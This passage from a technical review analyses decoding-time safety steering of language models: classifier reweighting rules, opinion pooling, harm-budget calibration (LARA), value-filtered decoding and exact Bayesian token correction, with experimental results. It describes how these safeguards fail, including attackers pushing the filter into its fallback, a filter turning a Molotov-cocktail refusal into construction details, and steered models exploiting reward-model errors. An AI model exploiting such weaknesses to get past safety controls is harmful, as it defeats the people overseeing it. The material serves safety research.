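If scores lie between 0 and 1, the exponential rule can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e^λ, so it cannot completely rule out a token, even one that the classifier scores at 0. With a strength of λ = 2, the maximum factor is about 7.4. Suppose the generator gives a dangerous token a probability of 0.99, the classifier scores it at 0, and every alternative scores 1. After reweighting, the dangerous token still has a probability of 0.93.

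A higher strength raises the limit. Bringing this token below 1% takes a strength of about 9.2. But at that strength, a difference of 0.1 between two harmless tokens' scores changes their odds by a factor of 2.5, so trivial score differences start to change ordinary text.

Even with this limit on the penalty, *Reward-Augmented Decoding* achieved the lowest average maximum toxicity of all the methods compared in the GPT-2 Large detoxification tests, including several that retrain the generator. This is the toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt, averaged over prompts. But the prompts were ordinary web text, where a generator rarely concentrates its probability on a toxic word. A limited penalty is more of a problem after a request for something dangerous, when the generator may put nearly all its probability on complying.

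The power rule has no such limit, because s can be arbitrarily close to zero. A score of exactly zero is a true veto, but most classifiers produce their scores with the logistic function, which approaches zero without reaching it (except when the computer rounds a very small result down). A classifier logit of −10, for example, becomes a score of 0.000045, which means odds of about 22,000 to 1 against the token being safe. If the generator gives that token a probability of 0.999, and its only alternative has a probability of 0.001 and a score of 0.9, the plain product leaves the dangerous token with a probability of 4.8%. The program would choose it about once in 21 draws. Squaring the scores reduces this to about once in 400,000. In practice, a multiplicative rule therefore only approximates a veto, and how closely it does so depends on the strength and on how small the classifier's scores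 get.

An equal average always leaves a token at least half its original probability. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare averaging to a random dictatorship, because drawing from an average is the same as picking one of the models at random and letting it choose alone. In a safety system, the unprotected generator would choose half of all tokens. If the generator had an independent 50% chance of choosing a harmful token at each of ten steps, an equal average would let at least one through 94% of the time.

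Only the cutoff gives an exact veto with an ordinary classifier, because it turns every score below the threshold into zero. But it ignores all differences between scores above the threshold, so B, with a classifier score of 0.60, is the most likely choice, with a probability of 60%.

### When every candidate scores badly

Under the power rule, as with the plain product, a factor c common to all the scores cancels at any strength γ because it multiplies every weight by the same c^γ. A classifier that gives every token the same low score therefore leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

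In the exponential rule, a constant added to every score cancels out. A common factor does not, so halving every score has the same effect as halving the strength. The two rules therefore behave differently when all the candidates have low scores. The exponential rule treats a pair of candidates scored 0.9 and 0.8 the same as a pair scored 0.2 and 0.1, because the difference is 0.1 in both. The plain product favours the higher-scoring token by a factor of 1.125 in the first pair and 2 in the second. It therefore favours safer tokens more strongly when safe endings are rare, which is an advantage if the classifier can reliably distinguish a 10% chance of a safe ending from a 20% chance.

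Averaging fails when the classifier gives most tokens about the same score, as it would in harmless text. Dividing those scores by their sum gives a nearly uniform distribution, so an equal average with the language model's distribution would draw about half of all tokens almost at random from the vocabulary. Because a safety classifier doesn't measure grammar, choosing words by its scores alone will produce nonsense. Averaging is workable only if the second distribution comes from a model that can write, such as a version of the generator with safety training.

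Rescaling also cancels any factor shared by all the scores, so the reweighted distribution doesn't show how dangerous the situation is. Under the plain product, the sum of the weights before rescaling estimates the prefix's safety value. The system already computes this sum to rescale the weights, so it can monitor it and switch to a fallback when it drops too low. The cutoff needs no separate check, because it leaves no tokens to choose from when every score is below the threshold.

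### What the theory of opinion pools adds

Statisticians were combining probabilities from several experts long before language models existed, and their results explain much of this behaviour. A *linear pool* is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. A *logarithmic pool* raises each expert's probabilities to a weight, multiplies them and renormalises, with weights that sum to one. The power rule resembles the logarithmic pool, but *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) gives the form that matches it most closely, in which a prior distribution is multiplied by a likelihood for each source of evidence, each raised to a weight. Here the generator is the prior and the classifier is the source of evidence.

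*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) illustrates the difference between logarithmic and linear pooling with two experts and three outcomes. One expert gives the first outcome 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two, and the other expert does the same with the second outcome. The logarithmic pool gives the third outcome 94.6% because it is the only one that neither expert considers very unlikely. A linear pool would give it only about 50%. Logarithmic pooling is better for safety because an acceptable token has to be both fluent and safe.

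Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, call the veto the "0/1 forcing property" and note that linear pools lack it. In their simulations of geological data, logarithmic pooling predicted best and linear pooling worst. Linear pools also lack *external Bayesianity*, the property that pooling gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after it. Suppose the evidence multiplies each outcome's probability by L. If two experts both apply it before a logarithmic pool with weights a and 1 − a, the result contains L^a × L^(1−a) = L, the same factor as if it were applied afterwards. With two weights of one, the result would contain L², which counts the evidence twice.

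Using several classifiers can count the same evidence twice. Yang and Klein combine predictors for different attributes by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct if the attributes are independent given the text. This may be reasonable for a violence classifier and a privacy classifier, but less so for two classifiers that detect the same kind of harm. If both score a token 0.5 for the same reason, the product is 0.25, so adding the second classifier only doubles the strength of the first. Roche notes that giving each classifier a weight of one assumes independent sources and can produce overconfident results, while weights that sum to one assume complete redundancy and tend to be too cautious. Roche proposes learning the weights from labelled examples.

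Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, also distinguish shared from private information. Two doctors who have seen the same scan and each put the chance of a disease at 90% should together say 90%. If they started from even odds and relied on separate, independent tests, multiplying their probabilities and renormalizing gives 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. Dietrich and List conclude that linear averaging may be a fair compromise between people but isn't justified as a way of finding the truth.

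Roche's formula also leaves the ratios between the remaining options unchanged when some options are removed. A sampler that scores only 200 candidates under the power or exponential rule therefore gives them the same relative odds as if it had scored the whole vocabulary. An average with normalised scores doesn't preserve these ratios. In the example, dropping token D changes the ratio of A to C from 0.99 to 0.72.

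Hinton's warning about overconfident experts is also the main objection to logarithmic pools. Suppose one expert gives the true outcome a chance of one in a million and another gives it 50%. With equal weights, a logarithmic pool gives it 0.1% and a linear pool gives it 25%. Neyman and Roughgarden show that, without restrictions on the experts, one such error can cause a loss so large that no method of adjusting the weights afterwards makes up for it. They get a positive result by assuming that the experts are calibrated, and this result still holds if no expert understates any outcome's probability by more than a constant factor.

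*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, argues that an extreme probability shouldn't get extra influence just for being extreme, because it may reflect the expert's starting assumptions rather than strong evidence. For example, someone who thinks a coin is fair gives any particular sequence of 20 flips a probability of about one in a million, without any evidence against that sequence. A safety classifier can also give extreme scores without good reason. If nearly all the training texts that mentioned a certain chemical were harmful, it may score every sentence about the chemical near zero, including a warning not to drink it.

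Although these objections are good reasons to doubt the classifier, they are weak reasons to average, because an average that protects harmless tokens from a mistaken veto also protects harmful ones from a correct veto. Allard and colleagues suggest a more limited fix for contradictory sources, keeping all probabilities within a range such as 0.001 to 0.999. Applied to safety scores, this would cap the penalty at a factor of about 1,000. A token with a very low safety score could then survive if the generator gave it a high enough probability, whether the score was right or wrong. The product with this floor has the same maximum penalty as an exponential with strength 6.9, but scores of 0.6 and 0.9 still have fairly similar effects.

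### Setting the strength

FUDGE leaves out the strength parameter, the power to which the safety score is raised, to follow Bayes' rule exactly. At a single step, a whole-number strength above one conditions on a stricter event than the one the user will experience. The square of the score is the probability that two independent continuations from the token would both be safe, and the fifth power is the probability that five would all be safe.

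This argument supports a strength of one only if the scores are accurate. DIRECTOR's strength of 5 and GeDi's strength of 30 may partly make up for weaknesses in their scores. If so, the strength both corrects the classifier and reflects how cautious the developer wants to be, and it is hard to tell how much of it is due to each.

Methods that compare language models have a more natural scale. *PREADD* (2023) runs the generator with and without an added instruction, multiplies the difference in each token's log-probability by a constant α, and adds the result to the log-probability without the instruction. Setting α = 0 gives the plain generator, and α = 1 gives ordinary prompting. Values in between give logarithmic pools of the two, with weights 1 − α and α. Values above 1 exaggerate the instruction's effect, and negative values push the text away from it. In both cases one of the weights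 is negative. Roche advises against negative weights for ordinary pooling because a token can then gain probability relative to another that both distributions rank higher. DExperts deliberately gives its toxic model a negative weight.

People usually choose the classifier's weight by trying several values and comparing the results. Khanov and colleagues chose a weight of 1.5 for LLaMA-7B because it gave the highest average reward on validation data. On the test prompts, it raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. Larger weights eventually lowered the reward, even though they used the same reward model to steer decoding and to grade the responses. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight emphasises short-term reward at the expense of the whole response's coherence. The reward model was also trained only on complete responses, so its scores for partial ones may have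 been unreliable.

A weight that works well in one setting also doesn't carry over to others. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* ran ARGS with a weight of 0.5 on four benchmarks and 1.0 on a fifth. Doubling the scale of a reward model's output has the same effect as doubling the weight, so a weight means little unless the reward model is also specified. Mudgal and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting reward against the divergence from the generator, which has the same units for every method. They consider only divergences below 10 for the whole response, because beyond that the steered model shows clear signs of exploiting errors in the reward.

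Chittepu and colleagues replace trial and error with a stated limit on harm. Their method, LARA, uses one model to score a response's helpfulness, r, and another to score its harmfulness, c. The developer sets a limit, τ, on average harmfulness, and LARA seeks the most helpful distribution that stays within that limit and close to the generator. The standard technique for such problems is a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which turns the limit into a penalty. The system maximises r − λc, using the smallest λ at which average harmfulness falls to τ.

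The λ that meets the harm budget is easy to find because average harm never rises as λ increases. LARA samples several responses from the generator for each of a small set of prompts and scores them all. It then runs a binary search over λ, reweighting the samples by an exponential of r − λc and computing the average harm for each candidate value. The search reuses the same samples, so it doesn't need to generate new text.

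Suppose the four tokens are four complete, equally helpful responses, and each one's harm is one minus its safety score. If the budget is an average harm of 0.25, a strength of 5 is stricter than necessary, with an average harm of 0.18, while a strength of 2.5 goes over budget at 0.32. Repeatedly halving the interval between them leads to a strength of about 3.4. The developer can change the budget and search again without having to interpret the strength itself.

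On Llama-3.2-3B, this procedure gave λ = 0.6. Chittepu and colleagues tested it with best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest r − λc. Lower values of λ exceeded the budget, and higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. With λ = 0, the responses were very harmful. Raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 made them only marginally less harmful but considerably less helpful.

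Token-by-token steering did much worse. According to the scoring models, every such method was less helpful than the unsteered model, though also less harmful. The best of them was CD-Q, the version of Controlled Decoding that learns to predict the reward of the finished response, and it became steadily less harmful as the penalty on harm rose. ARGS did poorly, which Chittepu and colleagues attribute to its scoring prefixes with a reward model meant for full responses. ARGS and CD-Q combine their scores with the generator's probabilities in much the same way, so the ranking suggests that the quality of the prefix scores matters more than the formula.

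When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses instead, best-of-N scored about the same at every weight. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that the calibrated weight helps then comes only from automatic scorers, and the study has no human ratings to check it against.

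LARA's harm budget applies exactly only to distributions over whole responses. Chittepu and colleagues describe its use in token-level decoding as a heuristic, because the correct next-token probabilities would require averaging over every possible continuation. The budget limits average harm, so a system can satisfy it while occasionally producing a very harmful response. The calibration prompts also have to resemble real use, because a harm penalty that suits everyday questions may be far too low for a user asking for something dangerous. As a precaution, Chittepu and colleagues suggest repeating the calibration on random resamples of the prompts and adopting one of the higher penalties that result, though they don't analyse how much protection this adds.

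## Removing tokens below a threshold instead of reweighting them

In May 2026, Einbinder and colleagues developed the token threshold into a complete method, *value-filtered decoding*, and compared it with exponential reweighting and additive scoring, using the same safety classifier with each. They mainly wanted to reduce unnecessary interventions, and a cutoff suits that aim because it changes nothing until a candidate token scores below it.

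### The optimisation problem and the algorithm

The exponential rule and the cutoff both minimise KL(q ‖ p), the divergence of the new next-token distribution q from the generator's distribution p, but under different constraints. The exponential rule requires the *average* safety value under q to reach a level c. Value-filtered decoding applies the requirement to each token:

q(w) = 0 whenever V(x, w) < c

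Here V(x, w) is the safety value of prefix x with token w added. If Z is the generator's total probability for the tokens that pass the threshold, the unique solution is q(w) = p(w) / Z for those tokens and zero for the others. This is because, for any q that meets the constraint, KL(q ‖ p) equals the divergence of q from this solution plus ln(1/Z), and only the first term depends on q.

In the four-token example, a cutoff of 0.5 removes token A. Requiring an average score of 0.5 is a much weaker constraint. An exponential strength of about 0.93 satisfies it but leaves A with a probability of 34%, even though A leads to an unsafe response 98% of the time. If the generator's average score is already above c, the average constraint changes nothing, however dangerous an individual token is.

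The program never has to compute Z. At each position it does the following:

1. Draw one token from the generator's unmodified distribution and score the prefix with that token added.
2. If the score is at least c, keep the token.
3. Otherwise, draw more tokens, up to K in total, and keep the first one that reaches c.
4. If all K fail, keep the one with the highest score.

*Rejection sampling* draws tokens from the model until one passes the threshold. The first accepted token is an exact sample from the truncated distribution, and the method avoids scoring the whole vocabulary. Scoring a candidate with a probe requires running the generator on it, but if the first draw passes, little of that work is wasted, because the generator has to process that token next anyway.

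The method becomes slower and less exact when acceptable tokens are rare. The main experiments allowed up to 40 draws (K = 40). If the acceptable tokens have a combined probability of 1%, all 40 draws will fall below the cutoff 67% of the time, and the program will use the best of the 40 rejected tokens.

### What exact safety values would guarantee

The safety value of a prefix, V(x), is the average of the values of its candidate next tokens, weighted by the generator's probabilities. If V(x) is at least c, every token the filter removes is below this average, so removing it raises the average. If V(x) is below c, as it may be for a dangerous prompt, every surviving token has a value of at least c and is therefore above the average. Einbinder and colleagues apply this argument backwards from the last token to the first to prove that filtering never lowers the probability of a safe response,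 as long as some token passes at every step. They also derive a *safety floor*, which guarantees that the probability of a safe ending is at least c when filtering continues from any prefix the filter can reach.

With exact values, the result is much stronger than this floor. Once a first token passes, the response is certain to be safe, whether the cutoff is 0.1 or 0.9. A finished response has a value of either 0 or 1, so any cutoff above zero removes every unsafe ending at the last token. The filter always has a token left to choose, because a prefix with a value of at least c has at least one continuation with a value of at least c.

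If the scores were exact, both the cutoff and the plain product would produce only safe responses, but only the plain product would preserve the relative frequencies of those responses. Any difference in protection between the two therefore comes from errors in the scores and from limits on how many candidates the program examines.

### Bounding unnecessary interventions

Even with exact values, the filter sometimes disturbs a response that would have ended safely, because the safety value can dip below c and then recover. Einbinder and colleagues bound how often this happens. Let V₀ be the safety value of the prompt and V_t the value after t tokens, and define

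S_t = [(1 − V_t) / V_t] ÷ [(1 − V₀) / V₀]

This is the odds of an unsafe ending, relative to those odds at the start. By Bayes' rule, it also equals the probability of the text so far among unsafe responses divided by its probability among safe ones. Among responses that end safely, S_t is a *martingale*, the mathematical version of a fair game: whatever the text so far, the expected value of S after the next token equals its present value. *Ville's inequality* states that a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k. The safety value is below c exactly when S_t exceeds [(1 − c) / c] × [V₀ / (1 − V₀)], so for a single prompt

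P(value ever falls below c, given a safe ending) ≤ [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − V₀) / V₀]

Across a set of prompts, the second factor averages to the overall share of unsafe responses divided by the share of safe ones, because each prompt contributes to the pool of safe responses in proportion to its V₀, which cancels the V₀ in the denominator.

About 86% of the generator's responses were safe in the calibration data from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with AI assistants. With a cutoff of 0.5, the bound is 1 × 0.14 / 0.86, or 16% of safe responses. It is 4% with a cutoff of 0.2 and 65% with 0.8.

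Counting responses gives the same figure for a threshold of 0.5. When the value falls below 0.5, a response is more likely to end unsafely than safely, so fewer than half of the responses that ever fall below 0.5 end safely. The rest are among the 14% that end unsafely. Therefore, of the 86 responses in every 100 that end safely, at most 14 ever fall below 0.5.

### Setting the cutoff with estimated scores

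The safety theorem, the floor and this bound all require the true safety value. The trained classifier only estimates it, and its scores differed from observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. With these estimates, S_t is no longer a martingale, and the filter can remove the wrong tokens.

Einbinder and colleagues recover one of the three results, the limit on unnecessary interventions, with a technique called *conformal risk control*. They let the unmodified generator answer a set of held-out prompts, keep only the safe responses, and record the lowest score each one reached at any token. A cutoff would have disturbed the responses whose lowest score is below it. They choose the highest cutoff that disturbs slightly less than a target share, α. With 860 safe responses and a target of 5%, the formula allows 42 disturbed responses, so the cutoff is the 43rd-lowest recorded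 score.

If a new safe response comes from the same source as the calibration responses, its probability of being disturbed is then at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets. In tests, the actual rate followed α closely.

Conformal calibration limits how often the filter disturbs safe responses, even if the classifier outputs random numbers, but it doesn't limit how many harmful responses get through. A poor classifier gives many safe responses a low score at some point, which forces the cutoff down to a level where it stops little harm. Calibration also doesn't limit how much a disturbed response changes, since replacing one early token can alter everything after it.

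### Errors near the cutoff

Einbinder and colleagues argue that a cutoff is less sensitive to errors in the classifier's scores than exponential reweighting is. With a cutoff, an error changes which tokens are removed only if it moves a token's score across the threshold c, while any error changes the weights under exponential reweighting.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of tokens. By this measure, if every score is within η of the true value, errors can shift the output of exponential reweighting with strength λ by up to tanh(λη/2). With a cutoff at c, the largest possible shift depends on how much probability the generator gives to tokens whose values are within η of c. Errors of up to 0.05 can't move any of the four example tokens across a cutoff of 0.5, so the cutoff's output stays the same. The same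 errors could shift the output of exponential reweighting with strength 4.7 by up to 12 percentage points.

The advantage reverses when a likely token is close to the cutoff. Suppose the generator gives 90% to a token with a safety value of 0.48 and 10% to a token with a value of 0.95. The classifier correctly scores the second token at 0.95 but scores the first at 0.52. This table shows the chance of a safe response if the unmodified generator writes the rest of the response after this token.

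| Rule | Correct scores | First token scored 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 53% | 53% |
| Cutoff at 0.5 | 95% | 53% |
| Plain product | 56% | 56% |
| Exponential, strength 4.7 | 72% | 69% |

An error of 0.04 is enough to make the cutoff, otherwise the best of the rules, no better than the unmodified generator. Errors can also make filtering worse than doing nothing. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.49 to a token with 60% probability and a true value of 0.55, and a score of 0.51 to a token with 40% probability and a true value of 0.45. If the cutoff keeps only the second token, the chance of a safe response falls from 51% to 45%. The safety theorem would rule out this drop if the scores were exact.

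Another theorem compares the two rules when errors push every score towards the cutoff c and possibly past it. The filter's average safety value is then higher than the exponential's by at least 2η(1 − M − P), where M is the filter's probability of choosing a token whose true score is below c, and P is the exponential's probability of choosing one whose true score is above it. But the filter has a stricter target in this theorem, because every token must reach c under the filter, while only the average must reach c under the exponential. In simulations with a 50-token vocabulary, the filter's advantage shrank as the errors grew for four of the five distributions tested. For one with two peaks, it fell from 0.240 with errors of 0.05 to 0.190 with errors of 0.20. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the stricter target rather than from tolerating errors better.

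Filtering may also make the classifier less accurate. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute inaccurate value estimates to a distributional gap in the training text. When a filter removes the generator's most likely tokens, it produces prefixes that the generator would seldom have written alone, and the classifier has probably seen few of them.

### Rejection sampling with a gradual cutoff

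A sampler can also reject low-scoring text with a probability that depends on how low the score is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, introduced such a method, CARDS, which works on short segments instead of tokens. It ends a segment where the generator becomes uncertain about the next token, since this often marks the start of a new phrase. A reward model then gives the text so far a score r, and the program accepts the segment with probability

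min(1, e^((r − τ)/β))

where τ is a threshold that rises over the course of the response, and β sets how tolerant the rule is. Every segment above τ passes. Below τ, the chance of acceptance falls exponentially, and as β approaches zero the rule becomes a hard cutoff. CARDS therefore treats good segments like a cutoff and bad ones like an exponential, which softens the sudden change at the threshold.

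Checking segments saves a lot of computation. With LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues generated 100 responses in 76 minutes, compared with 239 minutes when scoring candidates at every token and 235 when writing 20 complete responses and keeping the best. But the safety gains were small. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the share of successful attacks fell from 100% to 93% for LLaMA-7B and from 71% to 63% for Mistral-7B. Yet Mistral's average reward on HH-RLHF conversations rose from 5.05 to 12.49. A general reward model apparently rewards many things besides refusing harmful requests. Li and colleagues identify the reward model's accuracy as a critical bottleneck.

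They also argue that ordinary reward models remain accurate on unfinished text if each segment is complete in meaning. Their main experiments stopped at 128 tokens. *TreeBoN* (2024), which combines tree search with best-of-N sampling, found that on longer responses, partial rewards correlated only weakly with the full response's reward, even when the segments were complete in meaning.

### What happened in the experiments

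Einbinder and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B on prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, public datasets with many harmful requests. The classifier was a three-layer network trained on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled responses each. The baselines were the unmodified generator, exponential reweighting (Controlled Decoding), ARGS with the score added to the probability, and a token-by-token version of CARDS. All the steering methods used the same classifier, so differences between their results mostly reflect how each method uses its scores. CARDS is an exception because the token-by-token version removes the segments that are central to its design.

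The table shows the filter's results on HH-RLHF with K = 40. The unmodified generator's responses were harmless 84% of the time. The standard errors are about 2 percentage points for harmlessness and 3.5 for helpfulness.

| Target for unnecessary interventions (α) | Responses left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Responses that used the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 0.5% |
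| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 68.0% |

With a target of changing at most 5% of safe responses, the filter changed 17% of all responses without making them measurably safer overall. Safe responses can account for only about 4 of those 17 percentage points, so most of the changed responses would have been unsafe without the filter. The filter caught them but failed to make them safe, probably because the cutoff was so low that tokens only slightly better than the rejected ones could pass. It made responses substantially safer only when it was allowed to change a large share of safe ones. On BeaverTails, harmlessness was 86% without the filter, 86.5% at a target of 5% and 90% at 45%.

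The filter's clearest advantage over the baselines was that its responses were more similar to the unmodified generator's. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the baselines did, and sometimes better, though it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. On responses that the judge rated safe, the baselines lost similarity and helpfulness because they intervened more often. On responses rated unsafe, the methods performed about equally.

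The similarity measure somewhat favours the filter. It compares each response with a single response from the generator, and the filter keeps the generator's first draw whenever that draw passes. Controlled Decoding draws 40 candidates and chooses among them at random, so it would often produce a different response even at a strength of zero. Two ordinary samples from the same generator also differ, though neither is distorted. The result shows that the filter leaves many individual responses unchanged, which is useful, but it overstates how much the other rules distort the generator's distribution.

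The helpfulness measure also complicates the comparison, because the judge is instructed to count compliance with a criminal request as helpful and a refusal or a safe alternative as unhelpful. A method that responds safely to harmful prompts will almost inevitably score lower on helpfulness.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled the classifier's training data, judged the safety and helpfulness of the outputs, and served as one of the generators. A steering method can therefore score well by matching the particular way this model judges text, including a rule that any answer containing a slur is unsafe, even if it quotes the slur to criticise it. All the methods used the same classifier, so this probably affects the absolute safety rates more than the ranking. The researchers agreed with the judge on 256 of 280 examples (91%), but the 9% disagreement is a concern because many of the differences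 between methods are only a few percentage points.

### The noise test

To test robustness directly, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the scores at each step, with a standard deviation of up to twice the scores' own variation within a response. They compared the filter with Controlled Decoding at five noise levels, including zero, on each of the three datasets. The filter produced more harmless responses in 14 of the 15 settings. These are the results without noise and with the most noise:

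| Dataset | Generator alone | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Exponential, no noise | Exponential, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The filter's leads ranged from 1 to 14 percentage points, and each rate has a standard error of about 2 or 3 points. Assuming the two methods' results are independent, only five leads exceed two standard errors of the difference, and four of those are on PKU-SafeRLHF. Each dataset also contributes the same comparison five times with different amounts of noise, so the 15 settings are not independent confirmations.

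The choice of settings is a bigger problem. Controlled Decoding ran at a strength of 0.2, the weakest of the five used in the main comparison. At that strength, scores between 0 and 1 can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22, so the method had little effect that noise could disrupt. The filter ran at targets of 45%, 85% and 65%, so it could disturb about half or more of the safe responses. Einbinder and colleagues chose these settings to give both methods a similar value of c, as their theorem assumes, but they ended up comparing a strong filter with a weak exponential reweighting.

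The filter already led on all three datasets without noise. Adding the most noise lowered its harmlessness by 6 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and 3 on BeaverTails, while the exponential lost 0 and 1.5 points, respectively. This is poor evidence that a cutoff is more robust. A fairer test would set both methods to the same harmlessness without noise, then compare how much each loses when noise is added.

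### Failures and later evidence

The fallback breaks the safety floor because it accepts a token that the classifier scored below the cutoff. This had little visible effect in the experiments. At the strictest setting on HH-RLHF, 68% of responses used the fallback, yet 96% were harmless. Varying K between 10 and 80 didn't discernibly change harmlessness either. But the experiments used ordinary dataset prompts and included no attackers who adapt to the filter. Such an attacker would have good reason to look for prompts that make nearly all the likely tokens unacceptable.

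The published examples also include cases where the filter made a safe response unsafe. In one, the unmodified generator declined a request about Molotov cocktails and suggested legal alternatives. The filter replaced a token partway through the refusal, and the new continuation described how the device is made. Exact safety values would prevent this kind of failure, but conformal calibration does not.

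Independent tests still seem to be lacking. Einbinder and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a symposium during the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2026. Davidov's Hugging Face account has also released a trained classifier and reported further results in *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*. On 2,178 unseen prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, filtering with eight candidates reduced unsafe responses from 46.2% to 35.9%. Average helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, fell from 0.532 to 0.466. With this many prompts, the safety gain is about seven standard errors, which is much firmer evidence of an effect than the noise test provides. However, Llama was again the judge, and the test did not compare filtering with a rival rule.

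This classifier outputs the probability that a response will be *unsafe*, so the recommended threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a safety cutoff of 0.7. The threshold set by conformal calibration, which comes with the guarantee, is about 0.80, or a safety cutoff of 0.2. According to Hugging Face, the classifier barely intervenes at that threshold, and the unsafe rate stays close to that of the unmodified generator. A developer who wants more protection therefore has to use the lower threshold and give up the guarantee.

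According to the release, the generator's hidden states differ slightly depending on whether it processes a whole text at once or writes it token by token. A classifier trained on hidden states from whole texts can classify responses well and still fail to steer generation, so the released version was trained on hidden states recorded during generation.

*C-SafeGen* (2026), a later method, applies hard constraints to whole claims instead of single tokens. It divides a response into claims, checks each one with a guard model, and backtracks if the guard does not favor the permitted categories strongly enough. Adjusting the threshold moves the method between ordinary greedy decoding and strict enforcement. Backtracking lets it withdraw text it has already accepted, whereas value-filtered decoding has to continue from every token it keeps.

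## Making token-by-token choices add up to a safe whole response

A sampler that can't backtrack has to account for how the response might continue when it chooses each token. Otherwise, it can apply a sensible rule at every step and still give whole responses the wrong probabilities.

### The exact rule

With V(x) for the safety value of prefix x, Bayes' rule multiplies the generator's probability for token w by

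V(x, w) / V(x)

The decoder multiplies each token's probability by the safety value after the token divided by the safety value before it. The safety value is the chance that the finished response will be safe, so a token that halves it becomes half as likely.

Now apply the rule to a response of three tokens. Let V₀ be the safety value of the prompt and V₁, V₂ and V₃ the values after each token. The generator's three token probabilities multiply to its probability for the whole response. The three correction factors multiply to

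(V₁ / V₀) × (V₂ / V₁) × (V₃ / V₂) = V₃ / V₀

The intermediate values cancel, whatever the response's length. A finished response has a value of 1 or 0, so every unsafe response gets a probability of zero, and every safe one gets the generator's probability divided by V₀. Since V₀ is the same for every response, the result is the conditioned distribution.

In *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) derive this rule for any yes-or-no test of a finished text and show that no other token-by-token rule produces the same distribution. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove the rule for text that must follow a grammar and identify it as a *Doob h-transform*, a standard way of conditioning a random process on how it ends.

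### What goes wrong when the score ignores the future

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A generator writes three bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a string is valid if it contains exactly one 1. The generator is equally likely to write each of the valid strings, 001, 010 and 100, so each should have a probability of 1/3 once invalid strings are excluded.

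The usual way to enforce such a constraint is *masking*, which removes every token that makes a valid string impossible and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. The first bit can be 0 or 1, because each can still lead to a valid string. After a 1, the other two bits must be 0, so 100 gets a probability of 1/2. The strings 001 and 010 get 1/4 each.

The exact rule corrects the probabilities of the first bit. The generator completes a valid string 1/2 of the time after a 0, 1/4 of the time after a 1, and 3/8 of the time from the start. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives correction factors of 4/3 for 0 and 2/3 for 1. These make 0 twice as likely as 1, so each of the three valid strings has probability 1/3.

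Masking goes wrong because it rescales the probabilities at every step. After an initial 1, it removes half of the generator's probability at the second bit and half at the third, and each rescaling doubles what is left. The probability of the string 100 is therefore multiplied by 4, while the probabilities of the other two strings are multiplied by 2. This local normalisation favours prefixes from which most continuations are invalid, which are the prefixes a safety system should avoid.

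Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. The generator chooses an agreeable opening with probability 0.9, and only 1% of the responses that follow are safe. It declines with probability 0.1, and 99% of those responses are safe. The safety value of the prompt is 0.009 + 0.099 = 0.108. The exact rule gives the agreeable opening a probability of 0.009 / 0.108, or about 8%. A classifier that only detects harm in the text so far leaves it at 90%.

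Later steps can't fully correct this. Suppose the classifier scores harmful text at 0.02 and harmless text at 1 once the text is clearly one or the other. After the agreeable opening, the weights are 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 for harmful text and 0.01 for harmless text, so 66% of responses with that opening are harmful. The table compares this with applying the same scores to whole responses and rescaling only once.

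| Method | Agreeable opening | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 90% | 89% |
| Scores of 0.02 and 1, rescaled at each step | 90% | 60% |
| The same scores, rescaled once over whole responses | 21% | 14% |
| Exact safety values | 8% | 0% |

The middle two rows use the same classifier and differ only in where the normalisation happens. This difference changes the share of harmful responses from 60% to 14%.

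### How large the distortion gets in grammars

The clearest measurements come from systems that force a language model to write valid JSON, database queries or code. For a small grammar, researchers can list every valid string and calculate exactly how far the distribution produced by masking is from the model's distribution conditioned on validity.

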